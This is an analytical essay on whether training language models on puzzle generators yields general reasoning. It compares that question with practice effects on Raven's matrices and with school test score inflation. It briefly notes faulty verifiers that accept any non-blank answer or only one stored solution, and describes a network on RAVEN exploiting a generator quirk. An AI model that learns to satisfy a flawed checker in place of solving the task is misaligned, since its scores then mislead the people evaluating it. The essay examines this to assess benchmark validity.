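Some researchers write puzzle generators solely to produce training data, hoping to improve models' general reasoning. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that training aimed at a task generator can do more than inflate scores, because the trained models also improve on other puzzles and on competition maths. However, other kinds of training produce much of the same gain in maths. In comparisons that control for this, puzzle training usually adds only a little on tasks other than puzzles.

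### Endless puzzles with a checker

Puzzle generators suit reinforcement learning because each comes with a verifier that can identify a model's successful attempts, which training then reinforces. For example, a Sudoku generator can fill in a grid and blank out some cells for the model to restore. The verifier then checks every row, column and box. Blanking more cells makes the puzzle harder.

Three large collections appeared in May 2025. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 generators, ranging from algebra to games. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 types of puzzle. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) covers 36, with generators for 30 of them.

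SynLogic is a clear case of generator-targeted training. Many of its puzzle types come from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), its harder successor BBEH, and KOR-Bench, a benchmark whose puzzles require little outside knowledge. Few benchmark makers had published their generators, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own. They confirmed that none of their puzzles was identical to a test item, but the training still covered many of the same task types.

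### Gains on puzzles and on maths

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 52.3% to 59.7% on algorithmic tasks. In games it rose by 3.3 points, which is fewer than two problems in a test of 50.

Training on one category also helped with others. After training on algorithmic tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra accuracy by 22 points. But accuracy on ARC puzzles fell from 6.5% to about 4.2% after training on either algebra or games.

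The largest of these gains may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. The same model already solved 48.5% of the problems in MATH, so its geometry score of 1% suggests that it was often answering in a format the verifier did not accept. It could have learned the right format from any category.

To test performance outside the collection, the researchers trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH after 600 training steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 45.1% to 46.2% after 800, which could be chance, and each model gained only half a point on GSM8K. These gains are measured against the original models, so they do not show whether 600 steps on other material would have helped Qwen as much. That is a serious possibility, since Wang and Heckel found that equal training removed most of the reported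 gains on a related Qwen model.

Liu and colleagues trained base models on puzzles alone, using about 16,000 puzzles for a 7-billion-parameter model and 33,000 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The table compares the larger model's results with those of Qwen's own "instruct" version, which had ordinary further training.

| Test | Base model | Qwen's instruct version | Trained on SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
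| New SynLogic puzzles | 1.6% | 12.0% | 52.9% |
| KOR-Bench | 10.9% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| BBH | 58.4% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| BBEH | 3.3% | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 68.6% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

For training that included no maths problems, the gains in maths look impressive against the base model but smaller against the instruct version. The instruct version did just as well on MATH and on AMC, another school competition, and scored clearly lower only on AIME, by about three problems in 30. The smaller SynLogic model did worse than its instruct counterpart on both MATH and BBEH.

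Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on equal parts puzzles and maths, first to imitate correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then with 370 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning improved scores on unfamiliar puzzles but not on maths. The score on new Enigmata puzzles rose from 12.6% to 46.6% after the first stage and 62.6% after the second. The KOR-Bench score rose from 54.7% to 61.0% and then 65.0%. The AIME score rose from 16.6% to 62.0% after the first stage, which included worked maths solutions, then fell slightly to 60.6%.

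Part of a gain on the practised puzzles can also come from learning what a faulty verifier accepts. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Enigmata's verifier for Light Up, a grid puzzle, accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. A model trained against it could learn which solution the generator tends to store. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym verifier gave full marks for any non-blank answer.

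### Controlling for the extra training

The SynLogic project includes a better comparison. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter base model on maths and code, and another on maths, code and 17,000 puzzles, for the same number of steps.

| Test | Maths and code | Maths, code and puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |
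| AIME 2024 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |

The puzzles clearly helped on the two logic benchmarks, but SynLogic includes imitations of some tasks in both. The other three gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the AIME difference is less than half a problem. Still, the puzzles took up more than a quarter of the training mixture without lowering any of these scores, so they seem to have been about as useful for maths and programming as the material they replaced.

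Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger model from ByteDance. Adding 20,000 Enigmata puzzles to its reinforcement learning, with a comparable number of training steps, raised its scores by 0.4 to 1.9 points on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of science questions. They call this almost a "free lunch". The gains on all four sets are mildly encouraging, but they are weak evidence because they are small and each setup was trained only once. They saw no such benefit with the 32-billion-parameter model, and too much puzzle data made it lose some of what it had learned earlier.

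Sileo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on ordinary text and instructions, then repeated the training with puzzles in place of a fifth of the material. They repeated these runs five times, which makes chance less of a problem. They used supervised training on answers, whereas Reasoning Gym and SynLogic were designed mainly for reinforcement learning.

Training on Reasoning Gym raised the model's score on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, from 33.1 to 39.2, but lowered its score on the algorithmic part of BBH from 43.6% to 40.7%. Training on SynLogic lowered the BBH score to 41.6%, even though SynLogic contains imitations of BBH tasks, and did not help on DROP. The study's own collection of 50 generators did best, with 41.7 on DROP and gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points on three other reasoning tests. The DROP result is the best controlled evidence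 here of a substantial gain outside puzzles. Some of the gain may come from practice at giving short answers, which DROP also requires.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared puzzles with other training material. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from maths, science, Enigmata or knights and knaves. In knights and knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is who.

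| Training material | Gain on MATH (500 problems) | Gain on Enigmata puzzles | Gain on knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 points | 3.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Science | 20.8 points | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Knights and knaves | 24.2 points | 3.4 points | 76.6 points |
| Enigmata puzzles | 18.2 points | 26.7 points | 12.8 points |

Training on Enigmata's puzzles raised maths scores by 18 points, but training on science questions raised them slightly more, so most of the gain probably has little to do with puzzles. Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. The untrained model scored about 10% on GPQA, a four-option science test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so learning to finish with a valid answer would by itself have raised its score.

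### When the transfer happens

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining included a lot of maths, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its maths ability. Pretraining probably included few puzzles, and only training on the right puzzles improved puzzle performance much. This would explain why transfer ran mainly from puzzles to maths. The benefit to maths also depended on the order of training. A model already trained on maths fell from 82.8% to 78.8% on the maths test after further training on puzzles.

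Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report a much larger effect on hard maths. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned maths but had not undergone reinforcement learning, and trained it on four kinds of logic puzzle, first by imitating correct solutions from a DeepSeek model and then by reinforcement learning. Neither stage included maths problems.

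The main test was 100 olympiad-level problems. A problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 32 attempts. This was meant to show whether the model could solve new problems or had only become more reliable on ones it could already solve. The score rose from 16% to 23% after imitation and to 29% after reinforcement learning. It reached 36% with an added reward for correct solutions that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write.

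They also sorted the steps in the model's reasoning into types. Before training, the model rarely proposed tentative ideas or backtracked. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it did both on maths problems too. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of calculating and checking, but cut tentative ideas by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The extra reward brought both back, which may be why it helped.

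The overall rise of 20 points is too large to be chance, although each step of 6 or 7 points could be. Since the model saw no new maths, it must have made better use of what it knew. The experiment doesn't show that the improvement required puzzles. The model began by writing short solutions and learned from DeepSeek to write long, self-correcting ones. Imitating DeepSeek's answers to science questions might have taught the same habits.

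### New names, old rules

Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, measured what a model loses while it trains on one generator's tasks. They used bAbI, an older benchmark of 20 simple reasoning tasks. In one, the model reads that Mary moved to the garden and has to say where she is. The researchers added many more people, places and objects to the original generator, so it could produce hundreds of thousands of different examples per task instead of the usual 1,000.

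SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, scored 54.9% on bAbI before this training and was tested with entities it had not seen in training. Varied examples worked much better than repeating the original 1,000 examples for the same amount of training. Performance stopped improving at about 316 million tokens.

To prevent forgetting, they mixed in some general web text similar to the model's original training data, a technique called replay. A replay share of 5% to 10% was enough to keep the average score on eight general benchmarks steady. In a training set of 316 million tokens, that is 16 to 32 million tokens of web text, with the rest from bAbI.

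GSM8K was not among the eight, and keeping the model's score on it took much more replay. The share had to exceed 80%, which would leave at most 63 million tokens for bAbI. In one problem, James has 40 screws and builds four tables with four legs each, using two screws per leg. The original model correctly answered that 8 screws were left. After training, it did not double the number of legs and answered 24. Making maths problems 15% of the replayed material prevented the loss, even when replay was only 5% of the total and maths therefore made up less than 1% of all training tokens. However, the researchers had to know which ability to protect.

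Because the entities were unseen, the model could not rely on memorised names and answers, but the rules of the tasks stayed the same. The researchers left out one task because its rules did change. In that task, tired people go to the bedroom and bored people go to the garden. The model memorised these pairs, but this did not help it with new ones.

### Is mastering a generator an ability?

If a model can solve any Sudoku, it would be odd to call its Sudoku score inflated. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generators remove the worry about memorisation because a model never gets the same puzzle twice. This argument can extend to whole domains. A model that masters generators for scheduling, route-finding, algebra and so on can do all of those things. Under Chollet's distinction, this is skill rather than efficient learning, but it is still useful.

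A further claim is that training on enough kinds of puzzles produces general ability. Puzzles that look different often require the same steps, such as trying an idea, checking it and backing out. A model might therefore learn methods that work on most tasks by practising only a small fraction of them. Developers are increasing the variety of puzzles, and *TRON* (2026) describes 520 generators for visual puzzles alone. Sileo and colleagues found some support for the claim. A model they trained on only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had looked most useful in development did worse on most measures than one trained on the full collection.

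The argument about Sudoku seems right, but the claim about generality needs evidence from tasks for which nobody has built a generator. SynLogic's gains on BBEH and KOR-Bench don't provide that evidence. Maths is a better test, but the models had already practised it heavily. Sileo and colleagues found that training on Reasoning Gym tasks that a small model mastered completely did not transfer better than training on tasks it only partly learned. They suggest that the model may have mastered a narrow range of answers. Their tests did not include open-ended or real-world agent tasks, for which it is often hard to write a verifier.

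Puzzles used to test transfer can also easily end up as training data. *SAT-RL* (2026) tests its models on 1,901 Enigmata puzzles, while other researchers train on Enigmata. It would be safer to fix the training collection first and then have a different group invent new kinds of task for the test.

When Yang and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, its score on 700 new ones rose from 21% to 98%. This is a fair test of whether the model can solve puzzles of this kind, and the training is ordinary preparation for it, but the score is misleading as evidence that the model has become good at logic puzzles in general. On Enigmata's broader set, the model rose only from 2.8% to 6.2%, about the same as a model trained on maths, even though that set includes some knights-and-knaves puzzles.

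## Matrix puzzles: people taught the rules, networks trained on the generator

Psychologists had to deal with practised test-takers long before AI researchers did. One well-studied case is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses one kind of puzzle and a handful of rules. In three of four experiments, people who learned the rules from a short video solved over two more of the 26 problems than people who had not. A neural network trained on 1.2 million generated matrices solved most new puzzles of the same kind, but did little better than guessing when the figures had unfamiliar sizes or shades.

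### One puzzle and five rules

John Raven developed the test in the 1930s for a study of the causes of intellectual disability. Adults and children had to be able to take it at home or at work, and some could not read, so he used patterns instead of words. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, explain that Raven wanted to measure the ability to make sense of confusing material. His teacher, Charles Spearman, considered this ability a component of general intelligence, or g. Spearman had inferred g from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The main evidence that Raven's test measures g is that its scores correlate strongly with scores on other intelligence tests.

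A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses among eight possible answers. This is an invented example:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| small light triangle | small grey square | small dark circle |
| medium light square | medium grey circle | medium dark triangle |
| large light circle | large grey triangle | ? |

Each row contains a triangle, a square and a circle. Figures in the same row are the same size, and they get darker from left to right. The missing figure is therefore a large dark square.

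*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) identified five rules that account for most problems in the advanced version of the test.

| Rule | What happens across a row |
|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same, though it may differ between rows |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | Size, number or position changes step by step |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Adding two figures, or subtracting one from the other, gives the third |
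| Distribution of three values | Each of three values, such as three shapes, appears once |
| Distribution of two values | Two cells have a value and the third has none |

They also wrote programs that solved the problems by searching a built-in list of rules. A person who has never seen the test has to come up with the rules, work out which parts of the figures each one applies to, and keep track of the results.

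### Giving people the rules

Patrick Lösche, Jennifer Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn studied what happens when people are also taught the rules. They published four experiments in 2015, which Lösche (2016) reprints in *The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning*. The first experiment involved 644 German pupils with an average age of 12. About half, chosen at random, watched a video of nearly seven minutes that taught five simplified rules: "always the same", "progress", "one of each", "plus" and "minus". The rest watched a three-minute video with the usual instructions. All then attempted 26 problems, which the researchers had selected because pupils could solve them with the five rules.

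The effect size in the table is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Solved without the rules | Solved with the rules | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 644 pupils | 9.6 | 11.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 366 pupils | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 393 pupils | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 47 university students | 13.7 | 16.3 | 0.81 |

The difference in the second experiment could easily be chance. Some of the rooms were cramped, pupils may have copied from one another, and the group that learned the rules happened to have somewhat worse memory scores. When the researchers compared 160 pupils from each group who had similar working memory, those who had learned the rules solved about 1.5 more problems.

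The longer video also included more worked examples, which might have helped regardless of the rules. But in the third experiment, pupils who recalled none of the rules scored about the same as those who had never learned them. Pupils who recalled more rules did better, even after allowing for differences in working memory.

An advantage of half a standard deviation would equal 7 or 8 points on the usual IQ scale. The advantage on the full test is probably smaller, because the researchers left out ten problems that the simplified rules did not fit. In the coverage model's terms, the five rules covered all of the shortened test by design, and nobody measured whether learning them helped with anything else.

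Even with full coverage, the pupils who learned the rules solved fewer than half the problems. They still had to match rules to figures and remember what they had found. This may be why matrix scores correlated more strongly with working memory when pupils had been taught the rules (0.62 versus 0.46 in the first experiment, and 0.61 versus 0.42 in the third). Teaching the rules may therefore have changed what the test measured, making it depend less on discovering rules and more on keeping track of them.

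The evidence for this is mixed. The correlation with working memory did not rise in the second experiment, and a separate test of rule discovery predicted matrix scores equally well in both groups. Teaching the rules also had the least effect in that experiment. Alternatively, knowing the rules may have led people to use a more demanding strategy. Eye tracking in the fourth experiment showed that students who knew the rules studied the grid for longer before looking at the answers, and switched between grid and answers less often. They seem to have worked out an answer first and then looked for it. Because Lösche and colleagues gave no other test of reasoning, they could not tell whether teaching the rules had made the matrices a better or worse measure of intelligence.

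### What practice gains consist of

People also improve on Raven's test just by taking it again. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015), in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, tracked the eye movements of 35 people who took the advanced version twice. Changes in how people looked at the puzzles accounted for about a third of the variation in their gains. Once the researchers controlled for these changes, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant.

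The researchers conclude that participants had improved their strategy rather than their intelligence. This is plausible, but with only 35 participants, a real remaining gain could easily fail to reach significance. Participants' eye movements might also have changed because they had become better at reasoning about the puzzles.

The stronger part of Hayes and colleagues' case is a general argument, which Branwen (2014) quotes at length in *What does it take to show intelligence gains?* Suppose intelligence explains 60% of the differences between people's scores. If a person's intelligence stays the same between two tests, it contributes equally to both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The gain then consists entirely of other things, such as strategy, motivation and luck. Hayes and colleagues compare this to an athlete who learned to kick a target faster after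 watching a film about technique, which could not have made the athlete stronger.

The same argument applies to AI benchmarks. Differences between models on GSM8K might mostly reflect mathematical ability, while one model's gain from training on similar problems mostly reflects familiarity with them. A benchmark can therefore correlate strongly with other benchmarks across many models and still be a poor measure of how much ability targeted training has added.

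Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, make the bolder claim that gains from retesting have nothing to do with g. They combined 64 studies in which 26,990 people took a set of intelligence tests twice without coaching. Psychologists say a test has a higher g loading if it reflects g more. If retesting had mainly raised g, scores should have risen most on the tests with the highest g loadings, but they rose least on those tests. After correcting for measurement error and other problems, they estimated the correlation between g loadings and gains at −1.06, which they interpreted as −1, the lowest possible value.

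This result shows that retesting helped least on the tests that reflect g most, but not that g stayed the same. In the following invented example, g rises by 0.2 standard deviations, and people also benefit from practice specific to each test.

| Test | g loading | Gain from higher g | Gain from specific practice | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
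| C | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The correlation between g loadings and total gains is exactly −1, even though g has risen. Retaking a test is unlikely to make people much more intelligent, but the correlation alone cannot rule out a small effect.

The paper also reports a study of Raven's test itself, in which South Africans received about three hours of training. Across the items, g loadings and gains correlated at only −0.39. Other studies it cites found that preparation makes scores a slightly worse measure of g. For example, the g loading of one test fell from 0.46 to 0.39 after nine hours of practice.

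In *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, an online discussion of the paper started by Branwen (2014), one commenter asked when such gains would stop being "hollow". The commenter argued that if people could train every ability that IQ tests cover, the result would be indistinguishable from really having a higher IQ. Another replied that such people might only get better at IQ tests, because nobody can train for every intellectual task a tester might use. The same disagreement applies to developers who hope to build general ability by training networks on enough puzzle generators.

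Average IQ scores rose over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) argue that this was partly because whole populations got better at problems that depend on rules, and suggest that the improvement is similar to the effect of retesting. They note that Raven's test is especially sensitive to both retesting and the Flynn effect. If they are right, people can become practised at a test's rules without seeing the test.

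### A generator built from the rules

Once researchers had a list of the rules, they could write programs to generate the puzzles. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) drew on Carpenter and colleagues' list to build a dataset called Procedurally Generated Matrices. Their program chooses one to four combinations of a relation, an object and an attribute, such as "progression, shape, colour", then fills in random values and draws the puzzle. Only 29 such combinations are possible, whereas Chollet tried to make every ARC task unique.

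The researchers used 1.2 million of these matrices to train a network designed to compare the figures in a puzzle. It scored 62.6% on new puzzles generated by the same process, compared with 42.0% for a standard image-recognition network and 12.5% for guessing.

They also made versions of the dataset in which every test puzzle required something missing from the training puzzles. The table compares scores on these test sets with scores on new puzzles like those in training.

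| Left out of training | Puzzles like those in training | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Every other size and shade | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Some pairs of combinations | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Some single combinations | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| All rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| The upper half of the range of sizes and shades | 69.3% | 17.2% |

In the "extrapolation" test (last row), the network had trained on all the relations, but only with the lower half of the sizes and shades, and its score fell from 69.3% to 17.2%. A private test set drawn from the same distribution as the training puzzles would have shown only the 69.3% score. Barrett and colleagues warn that the test sets may differ in difficulty, so comparing the two scores within a row is safer than comparing rows.

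They think the network may have failed at extrapolation because it could not properly perceive sizes and shades absent from its training, in which case the drop is not purely a failure of reasoning. Poor perception is a less likely explanation for the 19.0% on unfamiliar combinations, because the training puzzles had included those sizes and shades and every relation, object and attribute, just not in those combinations.

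In another experiment, closer to teaching the rules, the network had to identify the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle during training, as well as choose the answer. Its score rose from 62.6% to 76.9% on the ordinary test, and from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of familiar combinations. The added training did not help on the extrapolation test, which used unfamiliar sizes and shades. The score there fell slightly, from 17.2% to 15.5%.

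### Finding the answer without the puzzle

RAVEN, a 2019 dataset, has 42,000 training puzzles and averages more rules per puzzle than Procedurally Generated Matrices. Researchers soon reported networks that outperformed people on it. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, explain that these results may have come from a flaw in the answer choices, which let a network score close to 100% when given only the eight answers, without the grid.

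The flaw arose because RAVEN's generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right answer. In the invented puzzle above, the right answer is a large dark square. Suppose three of the wrong answers differ from it in shape, two in size and two in shade. Six of the eight answers are then large, six are dark and five are squares. Anyone who picks the most common size, shade and shape will choose the large dark square without looking at the grid.

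I-RAVEN, a corrected version, builds the answers in a tree:

1. Start with the large dark square and add a copy with one attribute changed, such as a large dark circle.
2. Copy both figures and change a second attribute, adding a small dark square and a small dark circle.
3. Copy all four and change a third attribute, adding light versions of each.

The eight answers now contain four squares and four circles, four large figures and four small ones, and four dark figures and four light ones. No value is more common than another, so counting does not help. A network that saw only the answers scored 12.5% on I-RAVEN, the same as guessing, and 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR, another attempted correction. Procedurally Generated Matrices had a milder form of the problem, since a network that saw only the answers scored 22.4%.

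On RAVEN, a network could score well without learning any of the rules, by learning a quirk of the generator that was also present in the held-out test set. An easy check, which would work on any multiple-choice benchmark, is to hide the question and see whether the network still beats chance from the answer choices alone.

### A few sentences or a million examples

The networks of 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The best general-purpose models of late 2026 solve over 90% of the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2, whose rules are much more varied than those of matrix puzzles, so they can very probably solve most matrix puzzles presented as text. Puzzles presented as pictures may be harder, as they were for o3 on ConceptARC in 2025.

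Knowing the rules in advance spares both people and networks at least some of the work of discovering them. But the pupils received only a few sentences and some worked examples, which they had to apply using abilities they already had. The network in Barrett and colleagues' experiment started with no knowledge of shapes or relations and had to learn everything from the training puzzles. A pupil's score after learning the rules therefore still reveals a good deal about their other abilities, while the network's score mostly shows how well it learned from one generator.

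Barrett and colleagues say that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. That seems right, but they did not test it, and Lösche and colleagues did not test their pupils on problems outside the five rules. People's scores can also depend heavily on practice. In Barrett and colleagues' informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score over 80%, while newcomers often could not answer every question.

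Today's general-purpose models may have been trained on both the rules and generated puzzles, because descriptions of the rules have been in print since 1990 and researchers have released millions of generated matrices. A better test of whether a model can discover rules would use puzzles that neither source covers. Raven's advanced test contains at least one such problem, in which the figures gradually change shape. No other problem in the set uses that rule, and Lösche and colleagues left the problem out because it can't be solved with their five rules.

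## School tests with predictable questions

Teachers can prepare pupils for a test without seeing its questions by studying past papers to find which topics and kinds of question recur, then drilling pupils on those. Scores may then rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, which education researchers call score inflation. To detect it, researchers check whether the gain also appears on another test of the same subject that teachers haven't prepared pupils for. In several American school systems, much of the gain did not appear on the second test.

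### An old test in one district

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor city district that they promised not to name. The district published each school's results, and its tests had a reputation as high-stakes, meaning schools felt pressure to do well. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

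The table shows the median school's maths score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was typical for third-graders at the time of year when they took the test.

| Year | Test | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

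Scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched from Test C to Test B, partly because Test B used more recent and tougher national norms. By 1990, scores on Test B had risen to the level previously seen on Test C, but third-graders that year scored four months lower on Test C than third-graders had in 1986. Worse maths teaching probably doesn't explain that drop, because scores on Test B had risen. More likely, each score partly reflected preparation for whichever test the district was using.

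About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, which could explain the drop on Test C. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same design. The median maths score was at the 78th percentile on both forms, so neither low effort nor memorising leaked questions is likely to explain the drop, although extra practice before the second form could have hidden a small effect of either. Familiarity with Test B's usual questions would have helped equally on both forms, because their questions came from effectively the same distribution.

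The researchers also wrote an alternative to Test B that covered the same content in other formats, such as open-ended questions. They adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. In maths, about 700 pupils scored at the 61st percentile on Test B but at the 46th on the alternative. In reading, about 600 pupils scored at the 42nd percentile on Test B but at the 35th on the alternative.

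The results for reading were less consistent. The median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990. But reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that much of the case rests on one unidentified district and unidentified tests, and instead attributes rising scores to lax test security. The objection is fair, since outsiders cannot repeat the study. But the results on the parallel form are some evidence against the security explanation, at least in this district, because pupils who had seen the real questions should have done worse on new ones.

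### State tests and a national test

State-level evidence does not depend on an anonymous district. Researchers usually compare scores on a state's own test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Teachers rarely prepare pupils for NAEP because it has few consequences for their schools.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites the case of Kentucky in the early 1990s, where fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state's own test but not at all on NAEP. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. Other studies, including ones of Kentucky and Texas, found gains on state tests two to six times as large as gains on NAEP.

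RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* looked for score inflation within Kentucky's test, which reused some questions from earlier years. If teachers had drilled the old questions, schools with large gains should have done relatively better on those than on new ones. The study found no such pattern in reading and a modest one in three of four maths comparisons. The comparison may understate inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones and the same preparation could have helped with both.

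Over three years, the gain on New York's eighth-grade maths test was nearly seven times the NAEP gain over roughly the same period. Ratios like this can mislead, because a very small NAEP gain makes the ratio large even when the state gain is modest. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* also reports that Koretz attributed New York's rising results to inflation and a possible scoring error.

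More recent evidence suggests a smaller but persistent difference. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year trends in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic period. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies, including *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007), had found a difference of about 0.08.

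A difference of 0.05 is small, equal to moving a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, but it could add up if a state kept the same test for a decade. The states that improved most on one kind of test also tended to improve most on the other, with an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83. The difference could come from inflation, or it could come from teachers concentrating on their state's curriculum, parts of which NAEP may not test. To tell which, we would need to know what teachers changed.

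### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a test as a collection of skills with different weights. A skill's test weight is how much the score changes when pupils get better at it. Its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw, such as "these pupils are good at maths". In a simplified version, if pupils improve by gᵢ on skill i, which has test weight tᵢ and inference weight wᵢ, then

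gain on the test = Σ tᵢgᵢ

gain in the subject = Σ wᵢgᵢ.

If a school teaches more maths, or teaches it better, pupils should make real gains across the subject, and both sums should rise.

Reallocation means moving time and effort towards what the test covers. Suppose a test always covers the same six of ten equally important topics. Teachers spend more time on those six and less on the others, and pupils gain 10 points on each tested topic and lose 10 on each untested one. The test shows a gain of 10 points, but the gain across the whole subject is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. The improvement on the tested topics is real, and the test score misleads only because the untested topics matter too. If they mattered little, spending less time on them would be sensible.

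Coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from its scores. A preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test pointed out that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who knows the ratio 3:4:5 can see that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a long side of 10. If the short sides are 6 and 7, the long side is √85, or about 9.2, and the ratio doesn't help. Coaching therefore makes scores misleading even about the tested topic, because a pupil can get the question right without understanding the theorem. Koretz and Béguin accept that the line between coaching and reallocation is sometimes vague.

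Some of the patterns that teachers exploit are accidental, but test makers create others on purpose. They write close copies of old questions to make results easier to compare from year to year. In one study of a graduate admissions test, people generally found close copies easier than questions that used the same maths in a different style.

In *The roots of score inflation*, Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) examined two states' tests for opportunities of this kind. Koretz and Béguin cite an earlier version, which compared New York with Massachusetts, as showing persistent gaps in some state tests' coverage. The framework describes a series of choices that narrow a test. Officials leave part of the subject out of the curriculum standards, and test writers then leave out some standards and ask about the rest in a few familiar ways.

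Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation, because even a test that covers every standard can include only a few of the possible kinds of question about each. Koretz is responding to some defenders of high-stakes tests, who argue that if a test matches the curriculum, teaching to the test is just teaching the curriculum.

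This is also why a test can work well in trials and then fail once schools depend on it. Normally, pupils who are good at the tested skills are also good at the untested ones, so a small sample of questions is enough. Drilling the tested skills weakens that connection. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) therefore consider validity evidence from low-stakes conditions inadequate for tests used to hold schools to account.

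### Audit questions

NAEP is a limited check on state tests because it covers only a few grades, does not take place every year and may not match a state's curriculum. Koretz and Béguin instead propose self-monitoring tests, which include audit items, or questions that test the same subject but avoid the usual patterns. Some would cover important topics that the test normally omits, and others would ask about familiar topics in unfamiliar ways. For example, an audit item on Pythagoras' theorem might let students use a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number.

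The following results are invented.

| | Familiar questions | Audit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first year | 60% | 50% |
| Correct three years later | 72% | 54% |
| Gain | 12 points | 4 points |

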